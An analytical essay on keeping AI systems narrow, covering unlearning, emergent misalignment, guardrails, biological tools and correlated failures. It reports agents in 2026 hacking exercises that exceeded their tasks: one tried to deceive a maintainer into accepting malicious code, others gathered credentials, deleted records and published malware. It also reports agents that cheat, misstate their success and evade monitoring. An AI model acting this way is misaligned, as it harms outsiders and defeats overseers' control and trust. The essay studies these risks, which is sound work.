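Where broad training is necessary, a developer has to remove the unwanted skills afterwards. One method is pruning, which deletes the neurons that matter least to the wanted skill. The researchers tried it on networks that had learned two separate composite skills. They deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving one skill, but a little extra training often brought back part of the other, because the two skills shared neurons. A second method worked better. Before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted skill while minimising

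L(θ) + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²).

Here L is the network's error on the wanted skill, θ is its weights, and each group g contains the weights of one neuron. The second term penalises every neuron that stays in use, so training pushes the weights of unneeded neurons to zero. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training with this penalty, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill no matter how many neurons they pruned.

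They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in the programming language Python. Pruning and then retraining it took less data than training a small Python model from scratch. But they did not measure whether the pruned model had lost its other skills, so the only evidence that their method removes skills comes from the artificial task. Deleting parts of the model at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model's knowledge of Python is not stored in a separate part that a developer could cut out and keep.

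Developers can instead remove a subject from the data before training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out medical text, word fragment by word fragment, made training about 7,000 times less efficient at producing medical ability in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The effect grew with the amount of computation, which is encouraging for larger models. However, this removes only one subject, and a bounded tool should lose all but one.

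*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tries to narrow a general model by training it to forget everything outside a chosen domain. The method seems to suppress harmful abilities without fully erasing them, so it suits models that nobody will train further. Training a new model only on the chosen domain failed completely because the model never learned basic language. Researchers don't know whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless, filtered data, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

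### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers usually make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one, which means training it further on examples from one field. This adds a skill without removing the others, and it can change the model's behaviour far outside that field.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20 percent of a selected set of ordinary questions, for example asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. After fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers was about 50 percent for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

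Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example, for teaching. The researchers suspect that the apparent intention behind the examples matters more than their content.

Later work has made the effect look less mysterious, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes its cause as contested. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing the format of the training examples, from advice to code or the reverse, cut the misbehaviour by about half on average. Developers could use these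 distances to choose which questions to test, since they can be measured before fine-tuning.

The remedy is less certain. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) concludes that a little fine-tuning on good data reverses this type of misbehaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues at first seemed to confirm this when 40 examples of sound financial advice corrected a model trained on bad advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

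Training can confine bad behaviour to one subject. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that give bad medical advice but behave normally elsewhere, because the training penalised any change in their answers on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that without such a penalty, the broad change is more stable and efficient for the model to learn than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, but these did not produce a good narrow alternative.

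A hospital that fine-tunes a model on correct medical advice has little reason to expect the dramatic failures that Betley and colleagues saw. Testing the model only on medicine would still be a mistake. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that even harmless human-written data made GPT-4o mildly incoherent and misaligned after a few steps of training.

### Limiting what a model can do

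A general-purpose model can be part of a bounded tool if the software around it allows few actions. Inspectors can check this limit by reading the list of permitted actions and the code that enforces it, without having to understand the model.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones. A domain-specific agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools it needs for them, like an airline assistant that can look up bookings and issue refunds. A general-purpose agent takes on open-ended tasks with broad tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The same model can run either, so the two differ in what the agent is permitted to do rather than in how the model was trained.

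In a review of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents, only five contained general rules precise enough to check against an agent's actions. All five were for domain-specific agents, even though 55 of the 80 were for general-purpose agents. It is much easier to list what an airline assistant must not do than what an assistant with access to a whole computer must not do.

The researchers enforced such rules with symbolic guardrails, ordinary program code that blocks forbidden actions. For example, before the airline assistant cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked. The researchers studied agents for airline bookings, in-car voice control and medical records, and judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74 percent. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks.

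When the rules appeared only in the model's instructions, between 20 and 78 percent of runs broke at least one enforceable rule. The highest rate came from tests in which simulated users tried to provoke a violation. With the guardrails, no run broke any of these rules, because the code rejects any action that would break one. Models newer than the GPT-4o and GPT-5 tested here may break fewer rules without guardrails, but the guarantee that the guardrails provide doesn't depend on the model.

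The guardrails didn't make the agents less useful. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 36 to 48 percent and GPT-5's from 68 to 70 percent, although neither increase was statistically significant. One likely reason is that a blocked agent receives an error message and can try something safer.

Code could not enforce about a quarter of the requirements. It cannot reliably tell whether an agent has made up a fact, or whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. The method also depends on each permitted action being specific. Permission to run any program or visit any website covers too many actions for anyone to write a check for each. Whoever runs the system can also add a permission in minutes, without retraining.

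### Limiting what people use it for

A rule on use is the easiest to introduce, since it requires no change to the technology. It is also the only one of the three that can permit a good use of a function while forbidding a bad one. For example, it can allow people to search for papers on a virus to develop a vaccine, but not to make the virus more dangerous. An organisation can check compliance through logs and audits.

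Logs record what someone asked but not why, and even a clear record may not show whether a request was allowed. Hong and colleagues describe a benchmark for agents that handle customer records, in which the agent should refuse one question on privacy grounds but answer another that is almost identical. An auditor with thousands of logs and a rule such as "research purposes only" would face the same problem. Rules on use also work mainly by punishing people afterwards, which may be enough when the harm can be repaired but is a poor defence against ruin.

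### When bounded tools work together

A collection of tools may become general even if each tool stays narrow. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, saw this as a reason for optimism in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that very advanced AI was more likely to come from many specialised services than from a single general agent. Sotala (2020) defines a service, in Drexler's sense, as something that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time, which would include even superhuman translation.

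The services could become general because developing AI is a set of tasks that AI can automate. If no existing service can do a job, other services can build one that does. Drexler wrote in his 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that "automated service development is general intelligence". People could then have AI for almost any task without building one system that pursues its own goals across all of them.

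In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind start from a similar picture but reach a more worrying conclusion. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general, that pass tasks to one another. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent receives the request, asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them with code, and then writes the summary.

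This example is far from AGI, since any office divides work the same way. The more serious concern is that a much larger network could gain general ability without anyone noticing. Testers can't examine a network before its release, as they can a single model, because it has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems beyond any member's ability, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

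Drexler's optimism is more convincing when people decide which services to connect, and for what purpose, than when agents can find and hire one another. All four agents in the financial example could pass an inspection of their training, permissions and use, so an inspector also has to check which other systems each agent can call. Tomašev and colleagues would keep networks of agents separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and have a person check code, payments and messages before they take effect outside the network.

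### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Keeping a tool narrow also means resisting commercial pressure to turn it into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that AI systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. One reason he gives is that if a person's approval takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of that process, so removing the person becomes more attractive as the AI improves. Customers also want results more than advice, just as a driver would rather arrive than receive good directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?* likewise argues that today's laboratories build agents because their users want them.

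The other part is that agency can make a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next or how long to think about a problem will often learn more than one that can't. Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act when acting doesn't help.

The argument about intelligence is a weaker objection to the barbell strategy than it seems. A system can choose its own training examples without having permission to send emails or spend money. Developers could train a model through trial and error in a closed environment and then release it with very few permissions. The claim that an agent can match any tool also assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and safety depends on whether it has.

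The economic argument is harder to answer. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, who defended tools by pointing out that software can calculate the best action and then either display it or carry it out. But this also means that turning a tool into an agent may require changing only the last step. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the economic pressure to adopt them to persist. His argument suggests that voluntary restraint would not keep tools from becoming agents for long, though it doesn't show that keeping them separate is impossible.

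### A search tool that gains new abilities

Suppose a university builds its literature-search tool on a general-purpose model. At first, the tool takes a question, searches one database, summarises the results and retains nothing from the exchange. The university then adds memory, then the ability to run code, and finally permission to make payments. The table shows when the tool crosses each line.

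| Stage | Training | Permissions | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | Crossed from the start | Not crossed | Crossed only if someone misuses it |
| Memory added | No change | Not crossed if it stores only search notes | No change |
| Code execution added | No change | Crossed if the code can reach the internet | Crossed when the tool runs new analyses |
| Payments added | No change | Crossed if the tool can choose whom to pay | Crossed when it buys anything except papers |

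The tool never meets the training standard, because its model could already write programs and plan purchases before it had permission to do either. If the university had used a model that could only rank papers, that model could not have made use of permission to run code. Choosing a model with few skills therefore gives some protection against permissions being granted carelessly later, and neither of the other lines offers this protection.

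Memory is harmless in most cases, but it lets the tool continue a project for weeks, so the tool's work no longer has the fixed time limit in Sotala's definition. It also means that a misleading instruction hidden in one paper could affect later searches.

Code execution is the largest step. A researcher might reasonably want it to combine, say, the results of 40 drug trials, but this already goes beyond finding papers. If the code can also connect to the internet, the university can no longer list everything the tool might do. The tool could download other software, contact people or call other AI services.

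Letting a tool make payments adds little danger if it can only buy articles from approved publishers, up to $200 a month, because ordinary code can check the seller and the amount. If it can pay anyone, it can rent computers or hire another agent for a skill it lacks. A search tool that could pay anyone and also run code could assemble the kind of patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

The university could add all three features and still keep the tool within the permissions line. It would have to limit the memory to search notes, run the code on an isolated machine and restrict payments to the approved publishers. It would also have to refuse later requests for exceptions, such as letting the code download just one dataset for a researcher.

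## Are the losses from tools bounded and those from general agents not?

Limiting what a tool does doesn't always limit the harm that follows. The abstention version of the barbell adopts bounded tools boldly, which assumes that people can know in advance the most they could lose from them. Its case for restraint on general agents assumes that nobody can set such a limit on their losses. Both claims are only partly right. People can know the limit for most tools if they install them carefully, but not for some biology tools. General agents attacked several outside organisations in 2026, and the damage was modest, but no limit set in advance kept it that way.

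### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is an AI model that predicts or designs biological molecules, such as proteins. It fits the definition of a bounded tool well because it has a defined task and takes no action by itself. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, explains that such tools could speed up the development of drugs and vaccines by providing insights that used to take years of laboratory work. The same tools could also help someone develop a new pathogen.

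RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning that each needs a follow-up assessment. The other 29 were in neither category. The ratings cover what a tool could contribute to misuse, not how likely anyone is to attempt it or succeed. RAND adds that most existing assessments are static, so they may miss changes in the risk.

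Nobody can cause an epidemic with software alone. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and the companies that synthesise DNA among the remaining barriers, but judges that they are weakening. These barriers may also offer less protection against experts. Halstead points out in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that most of the concern about chatbots is that they might help novices, whereas some biological tools could extend what science can do. Estimates of the danger remain rough. At a June 2025 roundtable, summarised in Mount's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), specialists found bottlenecks in identifying and understanding these threats, particularly deliberate misuse.

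The most dangerous of these tools fail the capped-loss condition, because a pathogen can spread to people who have nothing to do with the tool, and nobody can say in advance how many. This may still fall short of ruin, since Scher and colleagues count new biological weapons among the catastrophes that humanity would probably survive. But the bold side of a barbell needs a known limit on losses, and probable survival doesn't provide one. Narrowness is only a rough guide to the worst harm a system can do, which is what matters for the barbell. Anyone who follows the abstention version should therefore restrict at least the 13 Red tools, even though they are narrower than any chatbot.

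Narrow tools and general agents can also make each other more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in a July 2026 brief that general AI systems combined with biological tools may have capabilities that tests of either alone would not reveal. A tool that only a specialist can operate becomes riskier if an agent can operate it for anyone who asks. This is a reason to restrain agents, but it also means that a society with both cannot assess their losses separately.

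### Narrow systems in criminal justice

Most narrow systems can't start an epidemic, but they can harm many people by repeating an error. One example of the poor record in criminal justice that Relins and Birks acknowledge is COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, Julia Angwin and other journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The program's developer objected that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people recruited online who had little or no legal expertise.

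In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Someone who spends longer in jail because of a wrong score can't get that time back. But society's loss is limited to the people the courts assess, and it builds up slowly enough for outsiders to measure it and judges to intervene. The limit can still be high because, as Relins and Birks note, a single flaw can affect many people at once when decisions are automated.

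### One flaw at a thousand sites

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to read scans, and at each hospital the software has a 1 percent chance of failing seriously this year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will have a serious failure, and the chance that more than 20 will is about 0.15 percent. Patients can go elsewhere while an affected hospital fixes the problem.

Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, and the 1 percent is the chance that it contains a serious flaw. Then there is a 99 percent chance that no hospital fails and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 fail together. The average is still ten failures, and each hospital's risk is still 1 percent, so a regulator who inspects hospitals one at a time would see no difference. The shared model looks safe in almost every year, like the investment fund with its rare crashes.

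In a 2025 report, the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, warned about this kind of failure. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine explain the reasoning in *AI and Systemic Risk*. If banks and funds rely on similar models, they are likely to hold similar investments and react similarly to bad news, which makes market swings larger. Only a few companies supply the models, so a fault at one of them could affect much of the system. Automation also leaves people less time to stop a spiral of selling, and models trained on past data cope badly with events missing from that data.

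This account describes how AI could worsen a crisis but doesn't measure how much risk AI has already added. The mechanism is still plausible because it doesn't require carelessness. Each bank may sensibly choose the model with the best record, and only someone who can see all the banks' choices will notice that they bought the same one.

### Capping the losses from tools

The most direct remedy is to use different suppliers. If five unrelated suppliers each serve 200 hospitals, the average loss remains ten, but all 1,000 hospitals fail only if all five models are flawed, a probability of one in 10 billion. But small failures become more common. The chance that at least one supplier fails is 4.9 percent, so at least 200 hospitals would fail in about one year out of every 20.

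Staged rollout also reduces the average loss. Suppose 50 hospitals install the shared model first, and a serious flaw has an 80 percent chance of appearing there before the others install it.

| Arrangement | Average number of hospitals that fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | Practically zero |
| One shared model | 10 | 1% |
| Five unrelated suppliers | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
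| One shared model, tried at 50 hospitals first | 2.4 | 0.2% |

Both remedies depend on assumptions that can fail. The five products may all contain the same general-purpose model under different names. Relins and Birks argue that every product built on such a model inherits its weaknesses. If so, the chance of losing everything could return to nearly 1 percent. A trial at 50 hospitals reveals flaws that appear in ordinary use, but it doesn't reveal a flaw that appears only during a pandemic, when every hospital would encounter it at once. To prepare for such a flaw, hospitals need a way to work without the software, such as enough radiologists who still read scans themselves.

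Liability gives developers a reason to look for flaws, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Insurers can run short too. If an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals whose failures are independent, setting aside enough money for 20 of them lets it pay every claim in all but 0.15 percent of years. If the hospitals all use the same model, it would need enough for all 1,000. Insurers may therefore refuse to cover shared models, or charge less to hospitals that use a less common one, which would at least make the danger visible. Insurance limits what the hospital pays, but it doesn't reduce the harm to patients unless the insurer demands better precautions.

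For finance, Cecchetti and Lumsdaine suggest larger capital reserves and better circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. They also want AI providers and users to bear some of the losses they cause. Such rules are familiar and seem achievable. They could bring most bounded tools close to the capped loss that a barbell requires, but somebody with authority over the whole system has to apply them.

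### Agents that attacked real systems in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a difficult hacking exercise. It ran the exercise 122 times, allowed internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against misuse. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. One of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs.

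In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm. But it says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert. AISI also admits that it described the task wrongly in some runs, which gave the agent reason to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. Agents also misbehaved in some runs without this error.

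The attack on Hugging Face earlier that month was larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained access to 956 stored secrets such as access credentials on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign of tampering with the models the public uses. Many of the agents had already found the correct answer to their task days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

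Anthropic (2026) examined four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. One model deleted records belonging to a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

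The time it took to notice these events matters for anyone who hopes to limit the losses.

| Incident | Harm to outsiders | Time until the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI exercise, July 2026 | None found | About 3 days |
| OpenAI exercise, July 2026 | Code run on 41 servers, some private data and code copied | 8 days after agents first ran code on those servers |
| Anthropic exercise with an early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems | About 7 months |

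Senator Sanders' office gives a figure of "nearly two weeks" for the OpenAI case, which is closer to the time since 8 July, when the agents regained internet access. By either count, Hugging Face noticed first. It published its disclosure on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert.

### How often agents misbehave

All these incidents took place in hacking exercises, where developers had removed some of the usual safeguards. Other tests and ordinary use suggest that milder misbehaviour is common, though its frequency varies greatly between models.

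In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to complete a task. The test covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent. In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

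A company can therefore avoid most cheating by choosing its model carefully. But even at the lowest rate, 0.8 percent of tasks, an agent has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks if the tasks are independent.

AISI also found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. These rates come from hacking tasks and an older group of models, so they are not comparable with Gray Swan's.

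*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 percent of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and serious attempts to evade monitoring occurred at a similar rate. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them.

Rates like these don't show how much damage the agents do. The best available evidence on severity is weak because it consists of unverified complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports and has a language model rate them. About 79 percent describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4 percent describe critical or irreversible harm. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a nuisance, so the true share of severe cases is probably lower. But past complaints can't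 show how bad the worst case could be.

### From harm to ruin

The incidents show that agents can harm outsiders when they take a task further than anyone intended, but not that an agent could cause ruin. Scher and colleagues offer a clear version of the further argument needed for that conclusion.

Scher and colleagues start from the way developers make these systems. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read those numbers to predict how a system will act in a new situation, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Developers have not managed to stop current models from cheating, which should be easier than controlling a system far more capable than people. As systems get better at pursuing goals over long periods, the same faults can do more damage. At some point a system might be able to prevent people from stopping it, and the hardest problems may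 appear only then, when nobody would get a second try. Scher and colleagues add that this point could arrive quickly if AI systems take over the research that improves them.

Some evidence from 2026 fits this argument. OpenAI found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. We would expect this if the argument is right, since more access helps with almost any goal. AI models are also becoming more capable. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models broke into a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no weaknesses.

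A sceptic could still reasonably conclude that these incidents were failures of ordinary security, and that developers are already fixing them. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had goals beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. OpenAI reports that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT.

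In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the argument itself. They distinguish a system's ability from its power, and argue that people will not give a system control over anything important until it has proved reliable in less important work. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, which would leave time to find and correct faults. The 2026 incidents weaken the first point, because the agents at OpenAI took access that nobody had given them. But they did not keep that access, as OpenAI began shutting down the runs on the day of its security alert. AISI stopped its own agents within an hour of being alerted. Anthropic's incidents don't show whether people can stop an agent, because the company found them only afterwards, in records of the runs.

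The disagreement is mainly about whether people could still stop much more capable agents, and experience with present agents can't settle that. The incidents make the early steps of the argument for ruin more credible, since agents with ordinary tasks sought access they were not supposed to have. There is no example so far of the last step, in which people notice and still can't stop the system.

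### Can a small stake in agents be capped?

An option contract limits the buyer's loss to the premium, however wrong the forecast. The largest possible loss from an agent depends on what it can reach and how long it runs before someone stops it. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all specialise in testing AI models, yet each has misjudged what an agent could reach, how long it would run before someone stopped it, or both.

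For the laboratory, the experiment may still resemble an option. The laboratory keeps the results if the agent succeeds, and can lose no more than everything it owns if the agent fails badly. Outsiders such as Hugging Face bear any further loss, as if they had sold an option without receiving a premium. Compulsory insurance would compensate them for ordinary damage, up to the limit of the policy. It would be useless against ruin, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it.

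A few experiments with agents come close to having a cap on losses. If an agent runs on a separate computer with no network connection, works only on copies of data, and produces results that ordinary code can check, the worst likely outcome is some wasted money. But these conditions rule out many of the experiments people most want to run. A research agent is much less useful if it can't search the internet, order materials or use other software, and allowing each of these increases the possible loss.

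Better monitoring helps, but it doesn't cap losses either. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have caught all the behaviour in its incidents, while another would still have missed the Mythos 5 case. These are estimates, made after the event, of how often a safeguard works, and a capped loss isn't supposed to depend on such estimates. The estimates also go out of date. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

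Spreading the stake over many small experiments is the usual way to make long shots safer, but works best when the bets fail independently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new task, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record.

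In AISI's exercise, too, later agents found and used material an earlier one had left behind, although each was supposed to work alone. A hundred small experiments with agents that can exchange messages may therefore be closer to the single shared model in the hospital example than to a hundred separate bets. Laboratories could reduce this danger by isolating the experiments from one another and using different models, much as hospitals could use different suppliers.

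Strict isolation can cap the losses from a small stake in general agents by limiting what the agents can reach. For capable agents with internet access, the supposed cap is a forecast of how the agents and their safeguards will behave. An error in that forecast changes the worst-case loss as well as the average, so these agents belong in the fragile middle of the barbell, however little the experiment costs.

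## Is supervised autonomy the fragile middle?

Under supervised autonomy, an AI system acts by itself while a person watches, approves its actions or takes over when something goes wrong. A supporter of the barbell would be suspicious of this arrangement because it looks like a sensible compromise between a tool that only gives advice and an agent that runs unattended. Like an investment fund with rare crashes, it may look moderately risky only because its worst failures are too rare to measure.

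### Why supervisors fail

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic case against relying on a supervisor. She looked at process plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person.

Attention fails first, since even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm works better, but then somebody has to notice when it breaks.

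Skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long period of only watching, they may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. Bainbridge feared that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

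The supervisor then has to take over after something has already gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

Bainbridge's most awkward point for AI is that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people, then ask a person to judge whether those decisions are right. She called this an impossible task.

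These problems can cancel out improvements in the system itself. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in 100 steps, and its supervisor, who is used to seeing mistakes, catches 95 percent of these attempts. Five harmful actions get through in every 10,000 steps. A better version of the agent attempts one only once in 1,000 steps, but the supervisor has grown used to good behaviour and catches only half, so five still get through. The company may assume that an agent ten times as reliable is also ten times as safe. It can't easily discover its mistake, because nobody records the errors that the supervisor missed.

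### Automatic braking and partial automation

Driving is a good test of Bainbridge's argument because cars with very different levels of automation share the roads, and police record many of their crashes.

Automatic emergency braking is at the modest end. It acts only when a collision is imminent and then returns control to the driver. *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a study by a partnership of carmakers and the US government. The study matched carmakers' data on 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. It found that vehicles with automatic braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, and that the reduction was as high as 52 percent in newer models.

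Crash warnings that leave the braking to the driver lose nearly half of the benefit of warnings combined with automatic braking. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance* reviews research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. One IIHS study found that a warning with automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by half, while a warning alone cut them by 27 percent.

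Partial automation steers and controls the car's speed for long periods, mostly on highways, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. Mueller reports that IIHS found no reduction in crashes for cars with these systems, compared with cars from the same makers that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking.

Partial automation may not be the reason that cars equipped with it crash less. IIHS (2024) found that Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while Rogues with only a warning and automatic braking had 49 percent fewer. But the extra benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation. Rogues with partial automation were also more likely to have good headlights, and the gap in crash rates was widest in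 the dark. In BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on the rate of lane-departure crashes.

This evidence is limited because the data don't show whether the system was on at the time of a crash. The cars were also between five and eleven years old, so newer systems may do better. An earlier study by PARTS, the partnership behind the braking research, found that technologies that actively keep a car in its lane reduce single-vehicle crashes. These include lane centering, a component of partial automation.

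Two crashes in 2024 show how supervision can fail. Ford Mustang Mach-Es under partial automation hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Shepardson reports that neither driver tried to brake, although Ford pointed out that one was impaired by alcohol. The National Transportation Safety Board found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. Ford's monitoring system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

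Both cases fit the problem Bainbridge described, but two crashes are little evidence of how often supervision fails. The statistics also show no extra benefit from partial automation, but they don't show extra harm. Partial automation is still a poor trade-off, because its possible benefit is limited and its failures happen at high speed. Mueller notes that if automation drove every mile on interstate highways without a single crash, deaths on American roads would fall by at most 17 percent.

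### Driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis have no driver, but they operate only within set areas. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same urban areas and years. The researchers, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, took data on Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. Waymo supplied its own mileage data.

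The two sets of records are not directly comparable, because Waymo must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. The researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

Waymo publishes its own analysis, which covers more than five times as many miles.

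| | IIHS study | Waymo's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million, through June 2026 |
| Cities | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin | The same four and Atlanta |
| Human comparison group | All drivers in the same urban areas, about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways | Passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most |
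| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo 0.28, humans 1.49 | Waymo 0.67, humans 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |

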